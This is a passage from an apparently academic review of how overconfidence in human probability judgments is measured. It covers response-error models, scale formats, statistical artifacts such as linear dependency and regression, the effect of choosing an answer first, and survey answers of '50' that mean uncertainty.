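| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 1.0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The formats differ only when an error carries the report past 50%. Suppose T is the belief in the likelier answer and the error takes the report down to 0.5 − d. On the half-range scale, the report stops at 0.5 and the choice stays the same. After folding, a no-choice report has a confidence of 0.5 + d, and the chance that the implied choice is right drops from T to 1 − T. The report therefore adds more overconfidence than its half-range equivalent, by

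d + (2T − 1)

Neither d nor 2T − 1 can be negative, so the model never predicts less overconfidence in the no-choice format. In the example with T = 0.6, the negative error gives d = 0.1 and 2T − 1 = 0.2. Together they add 0.3 to the overconfidence of half the reports, or 0.15 on average, which is the difference between +0.05 and +0.20.

If beliefs are spread evenly over the scale and errors are not very large, averaging this expression gives a gap between the formats of about 1.5 times the variance of the error. A third of the gap comes from higher confidence and two thirds from lower accuracy. In their 2000 review, Juslin and colleagues estimated an error variance of 0.02, which would make the gap about three percentage points.

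This is close to the gap of about four points in the personal-finance experiment, about three of which came from accuracy. However, the model also predicts that a change in difficulty should move the no-choice score more than the half-range score, and the opposite happened in the same experiment. The plausible wrong answers on the harder questions may have misled people, which the model cannot account for because it assumes calibrated beliefs.

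Response error could also help explain why Nemestothy found better Brier scores on the half-range scale. In the example with T = 0.6, the expected Brier score is lower on the half-range scale (0.265) than in the no-choice format (0.280) because the cut-off at 0.5 makes some errors smaller.

### Noise before the choice and noise after it

The predicted gap depends on the model's assumption that respondents choose according to T and that error affects only the number they write afterwards. If the error affected the belief itself, a respondent who briefly thought B was the better answer would choose B on the half-range scale too, and the two formats would give much the same score.

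Juslin, Olsson and Björkman modelled sampling error separately from response error. Sampling error arises because people learn from limited experience which facts go together, so their sense of the probabilities can be wrong before anyone asks them a question. Both models predict a moderate hard-easy effect, but their other predictions differ, and only the response-error model predicts more overconfidence on the full-range scale than on the half-range scale.

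A gap between formats is therefore some evidence of noise at the reporting stage. It is not conclusive, because choosing an answer might change how people think about the question, which could also lower their scores.

### Scale-end effects

On a half-range scale, random error can only raise the reported confidence of a respondent who is purely guessing, and can only lower that of one who is certain. This scale-end effect produces a hard-easy effect without any bias in what people believe. Hard tests contain many near-guesses, which errors push up, and easy tests contain many near-certainties, which errors push down. The two errors cancel out when about 75% of the answers are right, which matches the point where real studies cross over from overconfidence to underconfidence.

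Juslin and colleagues calculated that response error alone, with a variance of 0.02, would give a half-range score of about +0.06 when 50% of answers are right and −0.06 when 100% are right. When respondents are guessing, the effect is larger in the no-choice format. If every respondent holds a belief of exactly 0.5 and the errors are normally distributed with the same variance, the folded score is about +0.11, because an upward error counts as confidence in the stated answer and a downward error counts as confidence in the other one.

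Response error also flattens the calibration curve. People rate some answers at 50% when they privately think them more likely than that, so more than half of the answers rated 50% are right. They also rate some answers at 100% without being certain of them, so not all of those are right. Juslin and colleagues note that real calibration curves routinely show both features.

On the half range, the curve tilts around a point near 0.75. Reports above that point are too high and those below it are too low, so a test of medium difficulty can have a tilted curve but an overconfidence score of zero. On the full range, the curve tilts around 0.5, so reports are too extreme on both sides, which is the usual definition of overconfidence on a no-choice scale. This may be why Juslin and colleagues describe scale-end effects on the full range as "perfectly confounded with overconfidence bias". If each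 person rates each statement only once, a tilted full-range curve could come from noisy reports, extreme beliefs or both.

### Linear dependency

A hard-easy effect can appear even if people report their beliefs without any error. The overconfidence score is calculated by subtracting the proportion right from mean confidence, so plotting the score against the proportion right puts the same quantity on both axes, with opposite signs. Any luck in the proportion right therefore moves a point along a downward slope. Juslin and colleagues call this problem linear dependency.

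In one illustration, four groups all have a true accuracy of 75% and a mean confidence of 0.75. By chance, two get 80% right and the other two get 70%. The lucky groups have an overconfidence score of −0.05 and the unlucky ones +0.05, which looks like a perfect hard-easy effect, though all four groups are equally good and well calibrated.

Chance differences of this size are normal. If someone has a 75% chance of answering each of 20 questions correctly, their percentage correct will typically vary by about ten points from one test to the next. Their confidence varies less, so most of the movement in the overconfidence score comes from accuracy.

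Merkle points out that a judge whose reported confidence always equals the true chance of being right still shows a hard-easy effect across tests, because chance affects how many answers turn out to be right. An undergraduate who rushes through the experiment and gives numbers unrelated to the questions also shows the effect. Merkle concludes that researchers can't use the effect to distinguish good judges from bad ones, or one theory of confidence from another.

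The remedy is to split the questions into two sets, using one to estimate how hard the topic is and the other to calculate the overconfidence score. A lucky run in one set then has no effect on the other. *Overconfidence* (Klayman, Soll and colleagues, 1999) introduced this method, which Juslin and colleagues later used. Across eight topics, Klayman and colleagues found no significant hard-easy effect once they had split the questions this way.

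### Regression

When two measures are imperfectly related, cases that are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. This effect, called regression towards the mean, can make the same judgments look overconfident or underconfident depending on how the researcher sorts them.

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, used random response error to explain an apparent contradiction between two fields. In research on how people revise their opinions, psychologists sorted events by their objective probability and found that people's reports were too cautious. In calibration research, they sorted events by the probabilities people reported and found that people were too sure. Erev and colleagues showed that accurate beliefs with random error added could produce both patterns.

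Suppose equal numbers of events have true probabilities of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. People know these probabilities, but report them on a full-range scale with an error of +0.2 or −0.2, each half the time. Because the scale stops at 1, they report 1.0 for half of the events that are certain to happen and 0.8 for the other half. The average is 0.9, so they look underconfident. But reports of 1.0 come equally from events that are certain and events with a probability of 0.8, so only 90% of the events that people call certain happen, and they look overconfident. Across all events, the average report and the average true probability are both 0.5.

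Juslin and colleagues distinguish regression caused by measurement error from regression that would remain however many questions people answered. If people reliably know less than they think about one topic and more than they think about another, the differences will appear in every new test. These differences are real features of people's beliefs, but they need not be caused by a mental bias. They may reflect how well people's rules of thumb work for each topic.

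### How researchers choose the questions

The choice of questions can also create overconfidence without any bias in the respondent. In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) proposed a theory of how people answer questions such as "Which city has more inhabitants, Heidelberg or Bonn?" People first try to remember the figures. If they can't, they look for a cue, such as whether one city has a team in Germany's top football league and the other doesn't. Among pairs of large West German cities that differed in this way in 1988–89, the city with a team was larger 91% of the time. The theory predicts that someone who has learned this pattern will choose the city with a team and feel about 91% sure. If no cue helps, they guess and say 50%.

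Such a person is well calibrated if the questions are a random sample of pairs of cities. But question writers like surprising answers. Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, give the example of whether Rome or New York is farther north. Most people are surprised that it is Rome. The question isn't deceptive, but a test full of such questions will lower accuracy without lowering confidence.

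The alternative is representative sampling, in which the researcher defines a population, such as all German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and draws the items from it at random. Gigerenzer and colleagues predicted that overconfidence would then disappear. In their study, people were overconfident on a conventional general-knowledge test but not on randomly sampled cities. But the tests also differed in difficulty. People got 53% right on the first and 72% on the second, so critics replied that the difference in overconfidence was just the hard-easy effect.

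Juslin and colleagues tried to settle the matter by collecting results from many studies. They included only half-range studies of two-option general-knowledge questions, and classed a set of questions as representative only if the original researchers reported sampling it randomly from a defined population.

| Measure | Selected questions | Representative questions |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sets of results | 95 | 35 |
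| Mean confidence | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Proportion right | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Overconfidence score | +0.09 | +0.01 |
| Average size of the score, ignoring its sign | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The most striking result is that people were as confident on the selected questions as on the others, though they got fewer of the selected ones right. Gigerenzer and colleagues' theory predicts this.

Difficulty doesn't explain all of the difference in overconfidence between selected and representative question sets. Juslin and colleagues matched the representative sets on which people got less than 70% right with selected sets that had the same proportion right. Both groups averaged 65% right, but the overconfidence score was +0.10 for the selected sets and +0.05 for the representative ones. Only 12 representative sets were this hard, and the studies differed in other ways, so the estimate is rough. The comparison also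 shows that representative sampling did not remove overconfidence from hard tests.

### How much of the hard-easy effect remains

Juslin and colleagues then corrected some of the data for two of the statistical problems. They used 17 representative sets from their own laboratory, in which the overconfidence score fell by 6.3 percentage points for every ten-point rise in accuracy, a slope of −0.63.

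To correct for scale-end effects, they estimated the error variance at 0.02, the value that best reproduced the calibration curve and the spread of responses in almost 40,000 answers. They then kept the variance fixed, changed the difficulty of the test in the model, and found that response error alone would produce a slope of −0.22. To correct for linear dependency, they split the questions into two sets, as Klayman and colleagues had done.

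| Correction | Slope | Variation in scores explained by accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.63 | 51% |
| Scale-end effects | −0.41 | 31% |
| Linear dependency | −0.42 | 23% |
| Both | −0.20 | 6% |

With both corrections, the slope no longer differed reliably from zero. But its 95% confidence interval was wide (−0.47 to +0.07), so the data are compatible with either no hard-easy effect or a substantial one. Juslin and colleagues warn that mistakes may accumulate when one correction is applied on top of another. The safest reading is that these two problems account for a large part of the effect in this laboratory's data.

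The review says nothing directly about full-range scales, since its criteria excluded them. The model suggests that error would matter more there.

### Overconfidence that error does not explain

Brenner and colleagues accept that regression makes the data look different under the two ways of sorting them, but point out that mean confidence minus overall accuracy is the same either way. If that difference is positive, people were overconfident on average, whatever the slope of the calibration curve.

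This is a good reply for half-range data, where people choose an answer before any response error enters and the error can shift average confidence only at the ends of the scale. It works less well for folded no-choice reports, because the researcher infers the respondent's answer from the noisy report, so the noise affects both mean confidence and accuracy. The reply would work for the unfolded gap, but that gap does not measure extreme confidence.

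Brenner and colleagues also argue that random sampling is not enough to remove overconfidence. In one study, Griffin and Tversky chose pairs of American states at random and asked which had the larger population. People were 75% confident and 68% right. Among 25 randomly sampled data sets that Juslin, Olsson and Björkman had summarised, all five with accuracy of 65% or less showed overconfidence, averaging seven points. All four with accuracy above 78% showed underconfidence, averaging five points. A real hard-easy effect could produce that pattern, but response error and linear dependency would produce it too. The pattern is therefore stronger evidence against a theory that sampling alone removes the effect than against the error model.

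Their own experiment found a larger difference between confidence and accuracy. They gave 39 Stanford students descriptions of other students' personalities, such as "extrovert, intuitive, decisive", and asked them to predict answers to questions like "Do you enjoy gambling?" Some predicted one person's answers and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. Others predicted which answer most people with that personality had given, and how large the majority was. The two groups gave almost the same numbers. Overall, their confidence averaged 72.1%, but only 59.6% of their predictions were right.

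The response-error model gives a rough idea of how much of these scores noise could explain. With the variance that Juslin and colleagues estimated, the predicted half-range score is about −0.22 × (proportion right − 0.75). The table subtracts this prediction from each observed score.

| Half-range results | Proportion right | Observed score | Expected from error | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
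| Selected questions, all | 0.64 | +0.09 | +0.02 | +0.07 |
| Selected questions, hard | 0.65 | +0.10 | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| Representative questions, all | 0.72 | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0 |
| Representative questions, hard | 0.65 | +0.05 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| Brenner and colleagues, personality | 0.60 | +0.13 | +0.03 | +0.09 |

On this estimate, response error explains only about a quarter of the average overconfidence on selected questions. The choice of questions probably explains much of the rest. Question choice may also contribute to the personality result, since Brenner and colleagues picked questions to cover a wide range of activities rather than sampling them from a defined population. But response error can't explain a remainder of nine points unless the students used the scale much less consistently than the people in Juslin and colleagues' studies.

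The estimate may attribute too much to random error. A variance of 0.02 is a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. If a person answered the same question twice with independent errors of that size, the two reports would differ by about 16 points on average, ignoring cut-offs at the ends of the scale. According to Merkle, he and his colleagues had argued that the estimate probably includes systematic bias as well as random error, and had shown that the model can imitate data from people who neglect the answer they did not choose. He adds that *The role of random error in confidence judgment* (Olsson, Juslin and Winman, 2008), a reply to that work, also discusses how surprisingly large the estimate is. A close fit to the calibration curve therefore doesn't establish that the difference between belief and report is random.

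Klayman and colleagues designed three experiments to separate systematic overconfidence from the statistical effects that imperfect judgement makes inevitable. An overall bias towards overconfidence remained, but it was small on two-choice questions and large when people gave confidence intervals. It also varied between topics and between people, but not with difficulty once the researchers had accounted for the statistical effects. Random error alone cannot easily explain the stable differences between people, though some people may use the scale differently.

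Intervals are also the clearest case in which noise in the final report is not enough to explain overconfidence. Juslin and colleagues attribute most of the extra overconfidence in intervals to how random components of judgement interact with the format, plus a modest bias from people staying too close to their first guess. Those random components can include errors in what people remember or have learned, which would affect an interval before people report it.

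These findings are compatible with Olsson's (2014) conclusion in *Measuring overconfidence* that statistical artifacts can explain many instances of apparent overconfidence. Olsson was responding to writers in business and finance who cite such studies to explain failed start-ups and overconfident investors. A positive overconfidence score on one hard test is weak support for such claims. The evidence is stronger when the questions are representative, and when overconfidence persists on tests where people get more than 75% right. Juslin and colleagues found no half-range general-knowledge study that met both conditions and reported significant overconfidence.

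Whether the cause is random error or bias matters less to someone who has to rely on the reported probability. Brenner and colleagues imagine a client whose lawyer claims to be 99% sure of winning but wins only 75% of such cases. The client has been misled even if the lawyer privately held a more accurate belief. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy, because lowering all the reported probabilities might correct a general bias but would not make them more consistent.

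### Using repeated reports to reduce error

Averaging several independent reports of one belief should shrink random errors but leave any bias that affects every report in the same way. In the earlier example with T = 0.6, the no-choice reports of 0.8 and 0.4 average 0.6. If the researcher folds this average, confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, and the overconfidence score falls from +0.20 to zero. If the researcher instead folds each report before averaging, the score stays at +0.20.

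Averaging helps less on the half-range scale. The reports there are 0.8 and 0.5, which average 0.65, so the score stays at +0.05 because averaging can't restore the low report that the scale cut off. Near certainty, averaging doesn't recover the belief in either format. With T = 0.9, the reports are 1.0 and 0.7 in both, and they average 0.85. For questions near the midpoint, then, repeated no-choice reports can provide information about response error that is lost in repeated half-range reports.

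Averaging across people is easier, but it does not isolate response error. In 2000, Ariely and colleagues compared averages of different judges' probabilities with averages of the same judge's repeated probabilities, and reported that two to six judges were enough for a substantial improvement. Judges differ in their knowledge as well as their errors, so an average across judges can improve for both reasons. It can also be too cautious. If three people each have separate good evidence for an answer and each say 70%, someone with all the evidence might reasonably say 90%, but the average is still 70%.

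Repeated reports from one person come closer to testing the model, provided that the person does not remember the first number. If the second report copies the first, averaging the two does not reduce the error. A long gap or many intervening questions would make copying less likely, but a long gap also gives people time to learn the answer or change their minds.

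## Deciding whether respondents should choose an answer first

In the response-error model, choosing an answer doesn't change what people believe. It only lets the researcher record their answer before noise enters the report. But choosing may also change what people think about. On any scale, someone who has just picked London may look for more reasons why London is right, which would raise their confidence, or reconsider New York, which would lower it.

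### Reasons for the chosen answer

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people are overconfident partly because they rely on evidence for their chosen answer and neglect evidence against it. In their first experiment, 73 paid volunteers answered ten two-option questions in the usual way, choosing an answer and then rating their confidence from 50% to 100%. For another ten questions, they wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each answer before choosing. The results cover the 68 people who used the scale properly.

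| Measure | Usual procedure | Reasons listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion right | 0.629 | 0.669 |
| Mean confidence | 0.720 | 0.697 |
| Overconfidence score | +0.091 | +0.028 |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

Listing reasons reduced overconfidence by 6.3 percentage points, or about two thirds. Lower confidence accounted for 2.3 points of that reduction. The rest came from a higher proportion of right answers, although that increase was not statistically significant on its own.

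The volunteers also rated how strong each reason was. Their confidence correlated at 0.66 with the strength of the first reason they gave for the chosen answer, but did not correlate with the strength of the first reason for the rejected one. This fits the idea of selective attention, but people who already feel sure of an answer may also rate the reasons for it as stronger.

In the second experiment, 200 volunteers answered 30 questions in the usual way. For 30 more, they chose an answer, wrote one or two reasons, and then gave their confidence.

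| Reasons written after choosing | Overconfidence, usual procedure | Overconfidence, with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One supporting the choice | +0.098 | +0.094 |
| One contradicting the choice | +0.074 | +0.052 |
| One of each | +0.067 | +0.057 |

Writing a supporting reason made almost no difference, perhaps because people think of one anyway. Writing a contradicting reason helped a little, improving calibration significantly, but the fall in the overconfidence score was not significant. Koriat and colleagues' main analysis left out 11 of the 66 people in that group who had mostly written supporting reasons, but the improvement in calibration was still significant with them included. According to Sieck and colleagues, later researchers had trouble replicating the benefit of listing reasons.

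Everyone in these experiments chose an answer, so the results don't show the effect of choosing. In a closer test, another 44 people wrote one reason for each answer before they chose. Their calibration was no better than under the usual procedure. Koriat and colleagues concluded that the order of choosing and giving reasons made no appreciable difference, but noted that people could have chosen privately before they wrote anything. People could also do this under any no-choice protocol, because leaving out the instruction to choose doesn't prevent it.

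Research on perception has found a similar bias. *Symmetrical choices and biased confidence during uncertain personality trait judgments* describes how people decide which way a cloud of dots is moving. Movement in both directions affects their choice, but their confidence depends on movement in the direction they chose, and they seem to discount movement in the other direction.

### Comparing people who choose with people who do not

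If people favour evidence for the answer they have chosen, making them choose should increase their overconfidence. Sniezek, Paese and Switzer (1990) predicted this in *The effect of choosing on confidence in choice*. Chow (1999), in *The Effects of Choice and Ego-Involvement on Confidence Judgments*, describes their experiment, in which 104 students in three groups were given general-knowledge questions. One group chose an answer and rated its probability from 50% to 100%. Another rated the probability that the researchers had circled the correct answer. The third did not answer the questions but rated their chance of getting each one right.

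The result was the opposite of the prediction. All three groups were overconfident, but the students who chose an answer were the least overconfident, and those who rated a circled answer were the most. The students who chose were also better calibrated and got more questions right. Asking for the probability of being wrong instead of the probability of being right made no difference.

Sniezek and colleagues suggested that people consider both answers when they have to choose one, and focus on one answer when it is already circled. This is plausible, but they did not measure what the students thought about.

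Chow ran a similar experiment with 100 students and 45 questions. Half of the students chose an answer and used a 50–100% scale, and half rated a circled answer from 0% to 100%. After folding, overconfidence averaged about +0.08 for the students who chose and about +0.13 for the others. Those who chose were slightly less confident and got slightly more answers right, but neither difference was significant on its own.

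Chow told half of the students in each format that performance on the test predicted success in life. The overconfidence scores of students who were told this were +0.06 when they chose an answer first and +0.15 when they did not. The other students' scores were +0.10 and +0.12. This suggests that choosing first reduces overconfidence more when people care about the result, but the students who heard the claim did not report being more involved in the task than the others. With only 25 students in each of the four groups, this difference in the effect of choosing is hard to interpret.

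The students sided with the circled answer only 49% of the time, so it does not seem to have attracted them in general. In Ronis and Yates's experiment, however, people who did not choose an answer first leaned towards the circled one. A bias towards the stated answer may therefore explain some of the extra overconfidence in no-choice formats, but probably not all of it.

Most of the evidence suggests that choosing an answer first lowers overconfidence, but the effect may depend on the circumstances. Chow, Scherer and De La Castro reported in 1998 that people who chose an answer were more confident, more overconfident and worse calibrated than people who rated answers that were already circled. Those who chose also spent no more time on the task, which counts slightly against the idea that choosing makes people think harder.

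### Why choosing might lower confidence

Asking people for their confidence after they choose an answer gives them a second chance to think about the question. In *Overconfidence effects in category learning*, Sieck and Yates (2001) had participants learn to diagnose hypothetical patients from symptoms and give the probability of each disease. Participants were more overconfident when they gave only a probability than when they made a diagnosis first. Telling them to recall many earlier patients reduced overconfidence. Sieck and Yates explain both results with a model in which people often judge from the first example that comes to mind. A second prompt may bring another example to mind, which may support a different diagnosis.

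People seem to keep using evidence after they choose. In three experiments, *Post choice information integration* (2015) varied what people could see after making a decision, and this changed how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But more time to think could improve this discrimination without lowering average confidence.

A respondent's choice can also be evidence about which answer is correct. Suppose a person picks London on a hunch and then tries to recall some geography. If the hunch drew on something they can't now recall, having picked London is a reason to be more confident in it. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* presents a model in which it is rational to use one's own choices in this way, so a rise in confidence after choosing is not necessarily a bias. The paper advises caution in comparing confidence reports from studies with and without a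 prior choice.

### Fixation on the more familiar answer

Sieck and colleagues propose that people answer a general-knowledge question by sensing which option is more familiar, searching their memory using that option as a cue, and building an explanation of why it is true. If the explanation seems good enough, they choose the option, and their confidence depends on how convincing the explanation is and how easily the facts came to mind. They give the less familiar option little thought, which Sieck and colleagues call "option fixation".

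With option fixation, a person who favors London hardly looks for reasons for New York, whereas with a bias against contrary evidence, they consider those reasons but discount them. Drawing a fixated person's attention to New York should therefore be enough to lower their confidence in London. Choosing an answer first should also help, because the later request for confidence may prompt them to look for reasons for the option they neglected.

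The two groups in their personal-finance experiment that rated each answer separately provided a test of this. Their ratings did not have to add up to 100%, so Sieck and colleagues converted them:

confidence in A = rating of A / (rating of A + rating of B)

A student who gave one answer 90% and the other 30% would thus have a confidence of 90/120, or 75%. If the four groups were about the same size, the published test statistics imply that separate ratings lowered mean confidence and overconfidence by about seven percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. As the theory predicts, choosing lowered confidence only among students who had not rated the answers separately, but this difference was not significant for the overconfidence score.

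The students' responses to plausible wrong answers are better evidence of fixation. Making the wrong answer less plausible raised confidence by only 0.15 standard deviations in the half-range group, but by 0.67 among students who chose an answer and then rated both separately. The larger increase was about the same as the effect on accuracy, so the students who rated both answers were evidently taking the answer they hadn't chosen into account.

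In a second experiment, 141 students chose an answer to each of the same questions. One group then used the half-range scale, and another rated the two answers separately. A third group also rated them separately, but first assumed that each answer was true and wrote an explanation of why. Confidence was highest in the half-range group, by about ten percentage points if the other two groups had similar averages. Overconfidence was lowest in the group that wrote explanations, whose members became underconfident on some questions. Confidence was again most sensitive to the wrong answer's plausibility in that group (0.40 standard deviations, compared with 0.03 in the half-range group), but this time the difference between groups was not significant.

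The falls in confidence depend on the formula used to convert the ratings. When students rated the answers separately, the higher of their two ratings was still 75% or more at least half the time. The formula lowers a rating only if the two ratings add up to more than 100%. If a student rates the answers 80% and 10%, it raises the 80% to 89%.

It is also not clear that this is the right formula. It makes sense if the student knows that the two answers can't both be true, but then ratings of 90% and 30% are already inconsistent. If the student instead treated them as unrelated statements that could both be true, learning that exactly one was true should raise confidence in the first:

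0.9 × 0.7 / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.95

The same two ratings could therefore justify a confidence of 75% or 95%. Researchers also can't assume that people would make either adjustment themselves, since the participants studied by McKenzie and colleagues did not follow the normative model. Sieck and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement came from combining the ratings after the experiment. Separate ratings may still be useful for getting better-calibrated numbers, but they don't show that the students felt less sure.

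### Whether these results limit random-error explanations

Sieck and colleagues accept that random error can produce overconfidence, but they object that error models offer little guidance about when a change of procedure should raise or lower it. If one procedure produces more overconfidence, a supporter of these models can always say afterwards that it must have been noisier. Sieck and colleagues therefore argue that explaining the effects of choosing and of separate ratings requires a theory of the mental processes involved.

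This argument is too strong when applied to choosing an answer first. The response-error model predicts less overconfidence when respondents choose first, without assuming that either format is noisier, and the predicted difference is close to the one in the personal-finance experiment.

The argument works better for separate ratings. Suppose people choose an answer, hold beliefs spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and rate both answers with independent errors of the size that Juslin and colleagues estimated. Separate ratings remove the 50% floor that raises average confidence on the half-range scale, but the predicted fall in confidence after the conversion is still less than one percentage point. It would be larger if people were mostly guessing. Among students who chose an answer, confidence fell by about four points in the first experiment and by up to ten in the second. Random error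 around consistent beliefs is unlikely to explain falls this large.

Random error could explain another piece of Sieck and colleagues' evidence. When students gave one answer more than 75%, they gave the other more than 25% in 23% to 43% of cases, depending on the group. Sieck and colleagues take this as a sign that the neglected answer seemed plausible once students considered it. But someone who privately gives the answers 70% and 30% will sometimes report 80% and 30% through random error. Under the same assumptions as before, such error would put the second answer above 25% in about 30% of the cases where the first was above 75%.

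Ratings that generally add up to more than 100% suggest a systematic tendency, but not necessarily option fixation. People may instead be inclined to accept whichever statement they are shown. Merkle, Smithson and Verkuilen add in *Hierarchical models of simple mechanisms underlying confidence in decision making* that support for both error and confirmation-bias explanations has typically come from data averaged over people, which can hide important features of individuals' confidence. For example, some people may fixate on one answer while others are just inconsistent.

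### A design that separates choice from range

If choosing an answer commits people to it and inflates their confidence, overconfidence should be higher on a half-range scale than on a no-choice scale. Response error would have the opposite effect. Both could operate at once, and comparing the two formats shows only the net effect. If response error added three points to overconfidence on the no-choice scale and commitment added three points on the half-range scale, the comparison would show no difference.

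The three groups described earlier can separate the two effects. They are the workable combinations of choice and range:

| | 50–100% scale | 0–100% scale |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent chooses an answer | Rates the chosen answer | Rates the chosen answer |
| Respondent does not choose | Not possible | Rates a stated answer |

A half-range scale can't be used unless respondents choose an answer first, because people who doubt a stated answer would have no number to give. They could rate the other answer instead, but then they would be choosing an answer.

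Comparing the two groups that choose an answer first gives the effect of the range, and comparing the two that use the 0–100% scale gives the effect of choosing. Because no group uses the half-range scale without choosing, the design can't show whether changing the range would have the same effect on people who don't choose.

Chow's description confirms that Ronis and Yates used three formats: a half-range scale with a choice, a 0–100% scale with a choice, and a 0–100% scale without one. On the 0–100% scale, the overconfidence score was +0.098 with a choice and +0.165 without one, a difference of 6.7 percentage points. The half-range score was between these two. Choosing therefore lowered overconfidence, while the 50% floor raised it by a smaller amount. The usual comparison between half-range and no-choice scales combines these opposing effects, so it understates the effect of choosing.

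The response-error model predicts the same order. In the earlier example with a belief of 0.6, people who choose and then use the full range report 0.8 or 0.4. These reports average 0.6 and the people are right 60% of the time, so their overconfidence score is zero, compared with +0.05 on the half-range scale and +0.20 on the full-range scale without a choice. If beliefs are spread evenly and the error variance is 0.02, the model predicts a difference of about four points between the two full-range formats. Other causes, such as the influence of the circled answer or a second look at the question, would then have to explain almost three of the 6.7 points.

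To help distinguish these causes, the researcher can measure the effect of the stated answer by randomly assigning half of the no-choice group to rate one answer and half to rate the alternative. If the two average ratings add up to more than 100%, people are leaning towards whichever answer they are asked to rate.

The researcher can also ask the no-choice group to pick an answer after each rating and calculate the overconfidence score from those picks. If someone picks A after rating it 40%, their confidence counts as 40%. In the example, this would reduce the group's score from +0.20 to zero, the same as for people who chose first. If the score stayed higher than theirs, even after allowing for the influence of the stated answer, choosing first probably changed how people thought about the question.

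For two-option questions, asking for a choice first makes sense when the aim is to measure how well people judge their own answers. The researcher then has each person's actual answer and doesn't have to infer it from a noisy rating. A no-choice protocol is better when the aim is to learn how likely people think a particular claim is, such as a forecast of rain, because a choice adds an unnecessary step.

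## Telling respondents what 0, 50 and the numbers between them mean

The overconfidence score assumes that respondents use the numbers as probabilities, whether or not they choose an answer first, but some respondents don't. Someone who rates a statement at 50% may think it is equally likely to be true or false, or may have no idea. Someone who picks London and then gives it 20% may have noticed a mistake, or may just mean "not very sure". Researchers can't tell which from the number alone, so they need clear instructions and sometimes a follow-up question.

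### Answers of 50 that mean "I don't know"

When surveys asked about unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, surprisingly many people answered 50%. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, argued that some of them meant "fifty-fifty" in the everyday sense of having no idea. In their two studies, this excess of 50s (the "blip") appeared when people could give any number but disappeared when the scale listed the possible responses.

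Interviews support this explanation. In *Eliciting Probabilistic Expectations*, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff (2017) describe adolescents who thought aloud while answering questions about risk. When asked about the chance of getting HIV from sex, one said that it could happen or not, that it was "up in the air", and that the chance was therefore fifty-fifty.

The harm these answers do depends on the question. If half of the statements in a test are true, someone who knows nothing about a statement should say 50% anyway. But 50% is far too high for a rare event, or for one of four possible answers to a question. Suppose an event happens to 10% of people. Someone who says 50% for everyone has an expected Brier score of 0.25, while someone who says 10% for everyone scores 0.09, though neither can tell who will be affected.

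In a 1997 American survey, about 3,200 teenagers aged 15 and 16 gave the probability that they would die in the next year. Their mean answer was 18.7%, but the actual rate was about 0.1%. According to Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff, answers of 50 pulled the mean well above the median, which was about 10%. For example, if a quarter of a group says 50% and the rest average 10%, the mean is 20%. But the median was still about a hundred times the actual rate, so the 50s explain only part of the error.

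Critics of numerical probabilities were quick to cite these answers, and the survey dropped the whole set of questions for several waves. But the same teenagers' answers to other questions were informative. For example, the probabilities they gave of being in school a year later had a correlation of 0.64 with whether they were.

Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, lists questions from large American surveys on which 21% to 32% of the answers were 50. For some of these questions, such as whether share prices will rise over the next year, 50% is a defensible answer, so the shares don't prove that people misused the number. Gouret therefore looked for 50s that contradicted the same person's other answers.

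The data came from a survey in which people imagined investing $1,000 in a mutual fund. They gave the lowest and highest amounts it might be worth a year later, then the probability that it would be worth more than a particular amount. Someone whose lowest figure was $600 should be nearly certain that the investment will be worth more than $500. If they say 50%, they probably have no clear view or have not thought about the question.

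Across three waves of the survey, 150 (64%) of the 236 people who answered 50 to the first probability question contradicted themselves in this way. Gouret's method couldn't classify the other 86, because the amount in the question was within the range they had given, where 50% might be reasonable. So the true share of uninformative 50s could be higher than 64%.

Deleting every answer of 50 would discard some that respondents meant and keep some that were uninformative. Depending on the wave and sample, 24% to 40% of the answers that Gouret identified as uninformative were numbers other than 50.

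### Reducing and detecting these answers

The simplest remedy, which Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin used, is to show respondents a scale with the numbers marked on it instead of a blank box. The marks need to suit the question, so a scale in steps of ten would not work for rare events because it has no marks between 0% and 10%.

Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability*, found that people answered 50 less often when asked what percentage of a population would experience an event than when asked about the risk to one person. Children, less educated adults and people less comfortable with numbers gave more 50s, as did people judging events they felt they had little control over. A difference in mean confidence between two groups may therefore partly reflect how they use the number 50.

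Explaining the scale may not be enough. The youth survey described a percent chance as the number of chances out of 100 and gave examples across the scale, suggesting 46 or 52, not 50, for a chance that was "pretty even". Respondents also practised on two questions, about catching flu and eating pizza, and explained their answers. They still gave many 50s when asked about dying. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the explanation reduced the number of 50s.

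Researchers can also ask people what they meant by their answers. In 2008, the Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey, asked everyone who answered 50 to its stock-market question whether they meant that a rise and a fall were about equally likely or that they were unsure about the chances. Gouret objects that asking only people who answered 50 misses uninformative answers elsewhere on the scale.

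In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) avoided this problem. They asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, then asked whether each answer was a good estimate or meant that they did not know the chances. People were more likely to say they did not know after answering 50 than after giving any other number. These "don't know" answers were also less closely related to age, illness and visits to specialists, so the follow-up question identified less informative answers at any number on the scale.

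Researchers can still correct the overall distribution of answers after collecting the data. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, estimated how many people would have said 50 on a marked scale and redistributed the excess 50s over other numbers. They applied the method to judgments by experts in groundwater pollution, so experts can have this problem too. The correction can improve a group's average, but it can't show what any individual who said 50 believed.

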